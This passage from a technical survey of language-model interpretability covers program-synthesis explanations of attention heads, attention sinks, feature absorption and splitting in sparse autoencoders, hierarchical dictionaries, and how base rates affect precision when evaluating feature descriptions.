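        after_time = bool(before) and re.fullmatch(r"\d+:\d\d", before[-1])
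        activations.append(8 if token == "p.m." and after_time else 0)
    return activations
```

On the poster from the first section, the program predicts 8 for all three firings and 0 elsewhere. Its R² is 0.94, compared with −0.22 for the label "evening clock times".

Code can express accidental patterns as easily as real ones, so a program that fits its examples well still has to be tested on new text. For example, the real activations on the poster and in the decision-tree example are 6, 8 and 10, in that order. Adding a counter that predicts 6 for the first firing in a text, 8 for the second and 10 for the third takes only a few more characters of code and raises R² on the poster to 0.99, but the pattern is a coincidence. The three passages used to build the token graph contain one firing each, with activations of 8, 10 and 6, and the counter would predict 6 every time. Its squared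 errors on those firings add up to 20, compared with 8 for the simpler function.

### Asking a language model for Python functions

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a Python function for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3B has 672.

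Each function takes a text and returns an attention matrix. The matrix has one row per token, which lists the weights that this token gives to the tokens in the text and adds up to 1. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on passages from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and record the head's attention matrices.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
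3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, for Python functions that reproduce the matrices. The functions can use software libraries for arithmetic and for analysing grammar.
4. Run each function, score it against the real matrices, and give the worst possible score to any function that fails to run.
5. Show Claude the passages on which the best function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on other passages.
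6. Once every head has a program, test all the programs written for a model on each of its heads, and pick the best one for each head.

Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates, at a total cost of about $150, or nine cents per head.

The second step may hide some of what a head does. In a model like GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a passage of 80 tokens has 3,240 attention weights. 2.5% of these is 81, or about one per token. If nearly every token gives most of its attention to the first token, the list will contain little else, and Claude cannot see where the remaining attention goes.

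In steps 4 and 5, Hayes and colleagues compare matrices using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is a real row, Q a predicted row and M their average, the formula is

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

It is 0 for identical rows and ln 2, or 0.69, for rows with no overlap. To pick the best program in step 6 and to report results, they use a version of IoU for weights:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

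where A is a real weight, Â is the predicted one, and the sums cover the whole matrix.

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values in each position add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.12. Real and predicted rows both add up to 1, so if they share a fraction m of their weight, the IoU is m/(2 − m).

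### How well the programs fit

The best programs have a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B on TinyStories passages that Claude hadn't seen. By the shortcut above, an IoU of 69% means that about 82% of a head's attention is in the predicted places. The programs clearly beat three baselines: spreading attention evenly, sending each token's attention to a random token, and sending all tokens' attention to the same random token.

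Scores vary widely around these means, and a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%. The programs fit BERT worst, with low scores for most of its heads. BERT attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so there are more possible patterns to predict. For one BERT head, the program predicted a diagonal line of attention that isn't in the real matrix.

The paper reports some results inconsistently. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, but the main text reports 1,664, one per head. BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama together have 992 heads, so the lower number may exclude Llama-3B, or it may count only programs that are the best match for at least one head. The abstract also gives a median IoU, whereas the figures above are means, which the badly fitted heads pull down. The main text reports the best fit for Llama-3B, but an appendix describes that model's scores as generally moderate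 and GPT-2's matches as stronger.

For many heads, the best program was one Claude wrote for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. This is probably right, because many heads in a model do similar things. But it also means that Claude's program for a head was often worse than another in the collection. The method therefore relies partly on building a pool of plausible patterns and searching it, and a larger pool might improve the results even if the prompts didn't change.

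A larger pool of programs also makes it harder to compare models. Hayes and colleagues suggest that programs fit larger models better because each head in those models has a narrower function. But pool size could also explain the better fit, since TinyLlama and Llama-3B each have about 700 candidate programs, compared with 144 for GPT-2, and the best program in a larger pool will usually fit better. Attention to the first token, discussed below, is another possible reason.

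### Replacing heads with programs

A program that predicts attention well might still miss the part that affects the model's predictions. To check this, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention matrices with the programs' output while the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They then measured the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones.

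Replacing up to 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16%. A simple positional pattern did far worse, raising TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% of the heads. IoU was also a good guide to which heads are safe to replace. The rank correlation between a program's IoU and the damage it did was above 0.9 in magnitude.

These tests used the same collection of stories that Claude's examples came from, so Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads didn't significantly lower accuracy, and the researchers conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do.

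That conclusion is too strong, partly because the test replaces only the attention weights. The program describes which tokens the head attends to but not what it copies from them, whereas the skip-gram rules in "Extracting attention rules from the weights" describe both.

Accuracy might also hold up because the replaced heads contributed little. Hayes and colleagues raise this possibility because a few models did slightly better with some heads replaced, as can happen when unneeded parts are removed. Two controls help distinguish these explanations. Replacing a head with a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, tests whether the particular pattern matters. Setting the head's output to zero, called zero ablation, tests whether the head matters at all. Several groups have found that many heads that attend to the first token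 do not matter.

### Attention sinks

In many heads, most tokens give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker at the start of a typical prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, the content a head copies from it, is much smaller than those of other tokens.

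An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can still add almost nothing to the current token's vector by putting those weights on a token with almost no content. Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need this because repeated mixing would otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar.

Sinks make it easy to get a high IoU. The program "look at the first token" needs only one line of code. By the shortcut above, it scores 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, on a head that gives the first token a weight of 0.9. If the weight is 0.8, it scores 0.67, close to the average for GPT-2's best programs. Hayes and colleagues note that programs of this kind fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads and many high-scoring programs are not very complex. Sinks could also explain why larger models seem easier to describe, since Barbero and colleagues found that sinks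 get stronger as models grow. The random baselines don't rule this out, because they rarely pick the first token.

A program can score 0.82 and still be completely wrong about a head's output. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is zero, and 0.1 to a noun whose value vector has a length of 10. The head's output has a length of 1 and comes entirely from the noun, but the one-line program predicts an output of zero.

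Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker the smallest. As a program, this is

```python
import numpy as np

def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
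    for i in range(n):
        if i > 0 and tokens[i - 1] == "'":
            A[i, i - 1] = 1               # the apostrophe
        else:
            A[i, 0] = 1                   # the start marker
    return A
```

In a passage of 100 tokens with two apostrophes, deleting the `if` branch leaves 98 of the 100 rows unchanged. If the head follows the rule exactly, the shorter program still has an IoU of 98/102, or 0.96, even though it no longer describes the only thing the head does. The difference would show up if the score covered only the rows where the head attends to something other than the first token, or if it weighted each attention weight by the length of its value vector.

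Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on their sink heads. They ranked heads by how much attention each gives to the start marker and set the output of the highest-ranking ones to zero. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Heads deleted | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
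|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.21, 11.27 | 0.648, 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.31, 19.87 | 0.649, 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.18, 13.61 | 0.716, 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.71, 20.55 | 0.673, 0.631 |

Deleting an eighth of the heads did little harm. Deleting a quarter raised perplexity by 34% in one model and 167% in the other, yet multiple-choice accuracy fell by only two to four percentage points. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a program reproduces a head's behaviour. Perplexity is more sensitive. Hayes and colleagues report a 16% rise when programs replace 25% of heads, which is smaller than either rise from deletion and suggests that the programs preserve something useful. But the experiments used different models and texts, and children's stories are easier to predict than Wikipedia.

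Attention to the first token isn't a perfect sign that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways to find inactive heads in 14 models. They chose the heads afresh for each input, since a head can be idle on one text and busy on another. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on a large general-knowledge test within about one percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output was the most reliable guide. Looking only at attention to the first token would have missed some idle heads, including those that spread their attention over several tokens with little content.

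It can also be a mistake to assume that attention sinks carry no information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two language models barely reduced performance. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also process images and sound, finds that deleting heads with similar sink scores can have opposite effects on performance.

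Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found two kinds of attention sinks in transformers that process images (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026). Some have value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, so the head does almost nothing. Others have value vectors of normal length and send the same information to every part of the image. Setting the value vector to zero made little difference for the first kind but changed the model's final vectors for the second. Both kinds look the same in the attention matrix, so a program that predicts only the matrix would be identical for both. A description such as "looks at the first token" should therefore also give the size of what the head copies from that token.

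### Programs for neurons and features

There seems to be no published method that writes general programs for neurons or dictionary features in ordinary language models, although the token graphs and regexes of earlier sections come close for simple patterns. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model to write several testable hypotheses about a feature, including what might not activate it, but the hypotheses are in prose. Neuronpedia's "python-code" explanations are also prose labels, such as "import statements and class members". The name refers to the Python text used to train the small model whose components they describe.

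This is a little surprising, because a program for a feature only has to return one number per token instead of a whole matrix. The difficulty is probably that many features respond to meaning. A function can check for a colon or count brackets, but recognising sarcasm or a medical topic requires either a word list, which will be incomplete, or a call to another neural network, which makes the program hard to inspect.

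Code should have the biggest advantage for features that keep a running count. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found features like this in small models trained on artificial languages. In one language, an expression begins with an operator that takes one, two or three further expressions, and a digit completes an expression by itself. One feature fires exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence:

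```python
OPERANDS = {"one": 1, "two": 2, "three": 3, "digit": 0}

def predict(tokens):
    needed, fires = 1, []
    for token in tokens:
        needed += OPERANDS[token] - 1
        fires.append(needed == 1)
    return fires
```

For the sequence "two, one, digit, digit", the number of expressions still needed after each token is 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the feature fires only on the first digit. A token graph or a decision tree that tests nearby tokens can't express this rule for sequences of arbitrary length, because the count depends on every token so far.

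An exact program for this feature wouldn't show that the model uses the feature. Menon and colleagues fixed the feature at zero, at its maximum and at minus its maximum while the model completed several sequences. If the model relied on the feature to stop at the right point, it should have written too many or too few expressions, but it wrote the right number every time. Even a wrong program would therefore pass a replacement test for this feature (see "Testing a description on held-out text and inside the network").

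### Models built to be read as code

Another approach is to start with a program and make the network match it. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. `select` decides which positions attend to which, as an attention head does, and `aggregate` collects the content of the selected positions. This program reverses a text:

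```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the letters of "code", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3 and `opposite` is 3, 2, 1, 0. Position 0 therefore attends to position 3 and copies "e", position 1 copies "d" from position 2, and the result is "e d o c".

A compiler can turn such a program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know exactly what each part of the network does and can use it to check their interpretability methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled networks for this purpose and notes that these networks often have more layers than necessary. Unlike ordinary models, they also put all their attention on the selected positions.

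*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a network on data but restricts its design so that every part corresponds to a simple discrete rule. This guarantees that software can convert the trained network into a Python program that behaves identically, which people can examine with an ordinary debugger. The method only works on networks trained from scratch with this design, so it can't describe the heads of an existing model such as GPT-2.

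Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They first rewrite the whole network in a version of RASP. The resulting program behaves exactly like the network if the standard operation that rescales the network's vectors can be replaced by a linear one. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with readable operations such as "key equals query". They accept a program if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

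The method often produced short programs for tasks such as copying a sequence, finding the most common symbol and checking nested brackets. It worked only on networks that could also handle inputs longer than those in training. So even for a simple artificial task, a trained network may not contain a short program. Large language models also learn from ordinary text, and nobody knows in advance which parts of it follow rules that would fit in a few lines of code.

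## Describing families of related features

The formats covered so far describe components one at a time. Many dictionary features have close relatives in the same dictionary, so describing them separately causes two problems. A label can fit a feature and its relatives equally well. A general feature can also fail to fire on a word because a more specific feature fires there instead.

### Feature splitting and absorption

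When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one feature from the smaller dictionary often reappears as several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into one feature for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

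Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that detect the first letter of a word, a case where it is easy to check what a feature should do. They used Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for the model Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary has two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, since both features are easy to find and label.

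Absorption is harder to notice. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires there instead, and it responds only to variants of that word, such as "SHORT".

The model itself still represents "short" as a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read first letters from the model's vectors, and it classifies "short" correctly. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature.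 This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085's direction.

Absorption happens because training penalises feature activations. Suppose the model's vector for "short" is p + c, where p represents "starts with S" and c represents everything specific to "short". The vectors p and c are perpendicular and each has length 1. A dictionary with separate features for p and c needs two activations of 1, which add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between p and c reconstructs the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. The single feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, whether training penalises the sum of the activations or their number, but it requires the general "starts with S" feature to be inactive on "short".

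Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the dictionary learned a version of the general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present.

They also measured an absorption rate, which is the share of the probe's correctly classified words on which none of the main features for the letter fire and one other feature carries most of the information. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features carry the information together.

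The resulting exceptions look like the absence rules in "Extracting attention rules from the weights", but they come from the dictionary rather than the model. If a feature is labeled "words that start with S", the words it misses will seem random unless the description also mentions feature 1085.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed firings more generally. For each feature, they had GPT-4.1-mini write ten texts similar to the feature's activating examples and counted how many activated it. Of the 1,347 features with high-scoring labels that they tested in a million-feature Gemma Scope dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a control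 group of real examples. The average share of new texts that activated a feature also fell as dictionaries grew.

This would be expected if absorption is common, but Tian and colleagues didn't test how many of the misses it causes. They also excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionary because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when their examples were shortened.

### A label that fits every sibling

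The invented feature that fires on "p.m." just after a clock time now has two related features. One fires on anything that gives a time of day, and the other fires only on "noon". The test sentence is "Lunch is at noon, the tour at 2:00 p.m. and the film at 7:30 p.m. or midnight." As before, each clock time and each "p.m." is one token. The table shows how well the label "times of day" fits each feature, assuming there is no absorption.

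| Feature | Fires on | Precision of "times of day" | Recall of "times of day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of day | all six time tokens | 1 | 1 |
| "p.m." after a clock time | both "p.m." tokens | 0.33 | 1 |
| "noon" | "noon" | 0.17 | 1 |

The label fits every passage that activates any of the three features, so activating examples alone can't show that it is too broad for two of them. The usual tests hardly show it either. The scores in *DECODE* (2026), for example, measure how well a label separates a feature's activating passages from randomly sampled ones. Suppose a test for the "noon" feature has ten passages with "noon" and ten random passages that don't mention the time. A judge using the label "times of day" would classify all 20 correctly. If the ten random passages were replaced with passages containing "7:30 p.m.", the judge would say yes to all 20 and get ten wrong.

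In practice, labels can also be too broad, as with the web development label for the Dart feature in *SAEExplainer*. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's label along with its activating examples, the texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature than when they left the label out. They attribute this to labels that were sometimes too general.

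Two features with the same label may be duplicates (see "Writing descriptions in a structured language") or siblings. Comparing their activations on the same text would show which they are.

### Asking the explainer for the difference

A contrastive prompt shows the explainer what a feature's neighbours respond to and asks how the feature differs.

1. Find the neighbours. These can be features with similar directions, or features that often fire on the same tokens.
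2. Collect passages on which the target feature fires, and passages on which a neighbour fires but the target doesn't. Mark the firing tokens in both.
3. Ask the explainer what the first set has that the second lacks, and have it write one line that fits only the first.
4. Test the line on new passages of both kinds.

Absorption makes the first step harder. Feature 6510 and feature 1085 don't fire together on "short", so a search for features that fire together could miss the connection. Their directions may not be very similar either, since feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. It is more reliable to collect the words on which the target feature should fire but doesn't, and check which features fire on them. Chanin and colleagues did this using the probe, but a first draft of the label could be used instead.

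For the invented family, suppose that the general feature has lost the cases that the other two cover. The result could be this tree:

```
times of day: fires on "7:30", "a.m." and "midnight",
│             but not where a feature below fires
├── "p.m." after a time: needs a clock time just before it; not "a.m."
└── "noon": needs the word itself; not "12:00 p.m."
```

Each line includes a case that a reader might otherwise assign to the wrong feature. "12:00 p.m." is especially useful because it means the same as "noon" but activates the other two features instead.

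There seems to be no published experiment that adds passages from neighbouring features to an explainer's prompt and measures the effect on scores. The usual prompts, such as the one van der Ben and colleagues use, contain only activating passages. *Interactions between crosscoder features* comes closest to a contrastive prompt. It gives GPT-4o the ten tokens with the highest activations and 15 tokens with an activation of zero, each with five tokens of context on either side. But the 15 tokens are not chosen because a similar feature fires on them, and the instructions ask for the main pattern in the activations rather than a difference.

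The standard scores would probably understate the benefit of contrastive prompts. If a broad label already separates the activating passages from random ones, a narrower label can't score much higher, and it will score lower if it leaves out a real case. The passages in step 4 are a fairer test of that benefit.

The explainer may also describe an accidental difference. If all the "noon" passages happen to be about lunch and all the "p.m." passages about concerts, it could write "mealtimes". Using passages on varied topics would help, and so would changing one word at a time, as in the reading procedure for dashboards.

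### Finding parents in smaller dictionaries

Contrastive prompts distinguish sibling features, but someone still has to decide which features belong together and which is the parent. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent of another if it fires whenever the other fires. This definition suits the concepts in a model, but absorption can stop a learned parent feature from firing on inputs where its child fires.

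One way to find a parent feature is to look in a smaller dictionary, which has less room for specific features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 30 to 10,000 features on a small model that writes children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature fires on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own features.

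To draw such families as trees, they compare each feature in one dictionary with every feature in the next larger one. They compute the cosine similarity between the two features' activations, using only the tokens on which the larger dictionary's feature fires. Then they multiply the similarity by the ratio of the two maximum activations, which should give less weight to features that barely fire. If the product is above 0.6, the feature in the larger dictionary counts as a child, and the search continues from that child to the next larger dictionary.

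When a feature passes this threshold with several parents, Bussmann and colleagues keep only the most similar one to simplify the drawing, so the trees can't show that every feature has only one parent. They acknowledge that dropping the other parents hides some of the structure, and they present the trees as a way to explore possible cases of absorption rather than as a map of the model.

Researchers can also group features without looking for a parent, as Lu and colleagues did for their 128 families. Such a group has no activation of its own, so to test its label, a researcher has to define when the group fires, for example whenever any member does. A label that covers every member may also be too vague to predict much.

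### Dictionaries with nested sizes

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains small and large dictionaries in one. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the model's vectors on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as all 65,536. Apart from a term that revives unused features, training minimises

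L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x is the model's vector, x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum covers the five sizes.

The vector p + c for "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose there are only two dictionary sizes, with the "starts with S" feature in the inner dictionary and the "short" feature only in the outer one. If the "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If it fires, the inner dictionary reconstructs p and the error is ‖c‖² = 1. The outer dictionary can reconstruct the whole vector in both cases. Not firing still saves an activation, but it now increases the inner dictionary's error.

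The table compares this design with an ordinary dictionary, each averaging 40 active features per token. Bussmann and colleagues used first letters to measure absorption and splitting, as Chanin and colleagues had done.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the model's vectors explained | 72% | 70% |

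Absorption falls by about 90%, but reconstruction is slightly worse and training takes about 50% longer. Labels for the two kinds of features got similar scores. However, first letters are only one kind of family, and the training doesn't prevent absorption when the parent and child first appear in the same inner dictionary.

The nested sizes show roughly how general a feature is, but not which specific features belong to which general one. Finding those links requires a separate step, such as comparing activations as described above. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that a second training run may not produce the same useful features, so family labels may not carry over to a new dictionary.

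### Building the tree into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns a parent to each feature below the top level during training, and a child can fire only if its parent fires. As in the nested design, the upper levels must rebuild the vector without the lower ones. Training also moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose tokens are frequent or badly reconstructed.

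They first show that firing together isn't enough to make two features a family. The usual criterion, which they call activation coverage, is the share of the child feature's firings on which the parent feature also fires. They found a feature with no clear meaning that has perfect coverage for most interpretable features because it fires so often, on a fifth of all tokens. Another parent fires on time words such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children also concern time, but a third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". It qualifies as a child because the time feature is slightly active on those words, and any activation above zero counts as firing.

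Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires and use its direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of two cosine similarities:

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

where all the directions have length 1. Suppose d* for "noon" points halfway between a general time direction and a direction specific to "noon". If the parent has the first of these directions and the child has the second, both cosines are 0.71, and so is the score. A parent about politics would have a cosine near zero, and the score would be near zero too.

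To compare dictionaries, they sampled 100 parents from each and counted the pairs in which both features were among the five best matches for d*. Their trees contained substantially more such pairs than the other designs, including Matryoshka dictionaries. Part of this advantage comes from the training, which they designed to produce pairs that meet both conditions. Some pairs still fail the second condition, and many features never fire because the structure is rigid.

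The paper also shows several trees with descriptions. In one, a general feature has a child for company names, which divides into more specific groups. These trees are hand-picked examples without scores. No published work seems to have labeled a whole tree of features and tested whether readers, or another model, can use the labels to tell siblings apart.

### Dictionaries of dictionary features

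Another way to find what features have in common is to train a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 small. Their second dictionary has 2,304 meta-features and rebuilds each feature's direction from about four of them on average. These meta-features are the feature's parents, so a feature can have several. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combines meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system combines meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

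To label a meta-feature, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels and top activating passages of all the features that use it, and had it describe what they have in common. To test these descriptions, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked it which of five feature labels matched them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

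The test is easy because the four wrong answers came from random features. Labels such as "scientists" and "Germany" are enough to pick out Einstein from a list that includes rugby, but not from a list of German physicists. A harder version would use features that share most of their meta-features.

The meta-dictionary explains 55% of the variance in the features' directions. The rest includes what distinguishes each feature from its relatives, so descriptions built only from meta-features will be incomplete. When Bussmann and colleagues later used the same method on Gemma-2-2B, meta-features explained 55% of the variance for their largest ordinary dictionary but only 42% for a Matryoshka dictionary, which suggests that Matryoshka features have less in common with each other.

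The meta-features also resemble the features of an ordinary small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature with its closest match from such a dictionary, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Two different methods found similar general concepts, which is some evidence that these concepts don't depend entirely on the method.

Not every feature in a larger dictionary has a parent in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features and treated features as related if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no relative in the smaller one, including one that fires on "make sure". A method that requires every feature to have a parent would still assign these features to families.

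### Families that aren't trees

Einstein's six meta-features are hard to fit into a tree, where he would have to go under either scientists or Germany. Leask and colleagues give a simpler example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one feature has to fire for each object. These nine features form a grid. A tree could divide them by colour first or by shape first, and nothing in the data favours either order.

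Other families may be continuous. Engels and colleagues, cited by Leask and colleagues, found a cluster of GPT-2 features that represents the days of the week as a cycle. A tree would have to split the cycle, putting two neighbouring days on different branches.

A feature manifold is a set of related values that a model arranges along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that each feature fired on its own arc. As they added features, the arcs became shorter and the training loss kept falling slightly, up to dozens of features. Someone who labelled these features one by one would seem to find dozens of separate concepts, although the data contain only one circle.

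A family like this could use up much of a dictionary. In one of their simulations, a common concept forms a manifold, every other concept is a single direction, and adding features reduces the loss on the manifold only slowly. A simulated dictionary with 100 million features represents only 3 million different concepts, because most of its features cover small pieces of the manifold.

It isn't clear whether this happens in real models. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping and the dictionary didn't divide the shape into many pieces. Michaud and colleagues think manifolds may cause few problems if those in real models vary in the same way, but they leave the question open.

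A clustering program will produce a tree even when the features are arranged in a circle. Suppose a dictionary has 24 features, one for each hour of the day, whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring features are 15 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.97. If the program repeatedly merges the most similar features, its first merge is an arbitrary choice among 24 equally similar pairs. It will still return a complete tree, and an explainer could easily find labels such as "early morning" and "evening" for the branches.

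Researchers can check a tree made by clustering feature directions by comparing features on either side of a boundary between branches. If the features for 11 p.m. and midnight are on different branches but are as similar as those for 10 p.m. and 11 p.m., the boundary comes from the clustering rather than from the features. Researchers can also repeat the clustering with small random changes to the directions and see whether the same branches appear.

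Checking how often sibling features fire together is less useful, because features that each cover a separate arc of the same circle would rarely fire together. Cao and colleagues report that children of the same parent in their trees fire together less than 3% of the time, and they take this as evidence that the children represent different things.

For a continuous family, it may be better to describe the whole range once and then give each feature's position on it. A feature for evening clock times could be described as "clock times, strongest around 7:30 p.m. and inactive before 5:00 and after 10:00". "Noon" is a separate word and can keep its own branch. One way to find such families is to learn groups of directions as single units, as *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does.

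## Testing a description on held-out text and inside the network

Many published scores for descriptions come from tests in which the component fires far more often than in ordinary text. The procedure below avoids this and works for any description that makes exact predictions.

1. Fix the threshold for firing before looking at any results.
2. Set aside whole documents that played no part in writing the description.
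3. Include silent tokens, both random ones and near misses.
4. Run the description and compute precision and recall, and also correlation and R² if it predicts sizes.
5. Put the predictions in place of the component's real activations and measure how the model's output changes.

The threshold for marking tokens has to be the same for every description in a comparison. In its fuzzing test, *Semantic Regexes* marked tokens for the judge above 30% of the feature's maximum for the structured descriptions but above 60% for marked-text prose, so some of the difference between the two scores may come from the different thresholds.

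Testing rare features takes a lot of held-out text, and a feature that seems dead may fire on different text. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. About 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, only 5% never fired. With text closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, even in short passages.

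### How base rates change precision

Suppose a feature fires on a share p of all tokens. A description has recall r, and it wrongly predicts firing on a share f of the silent tokens, which is its false-positive rate. Out of N tokens, it gets N·p·r hits and N·(1 − p)·f false alarms, so

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a description matches 90% of the tokens on which a feature fires (r = 0.9) and 2% of the tokens on which it is silent (f = 0.02). If the feature fires on half of the test tokens, precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.01), or 0.98. If the feature fires on one token in a thousand, then 100,000 tokens include 100 firing tokens and 99,900 silent ones. The description matches 90 of the firing tokens and about 2,000 of the silent ones, so its precision is 0.04.

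| Measure | Half of the tokens fire | One token in 1,000 fires |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 |

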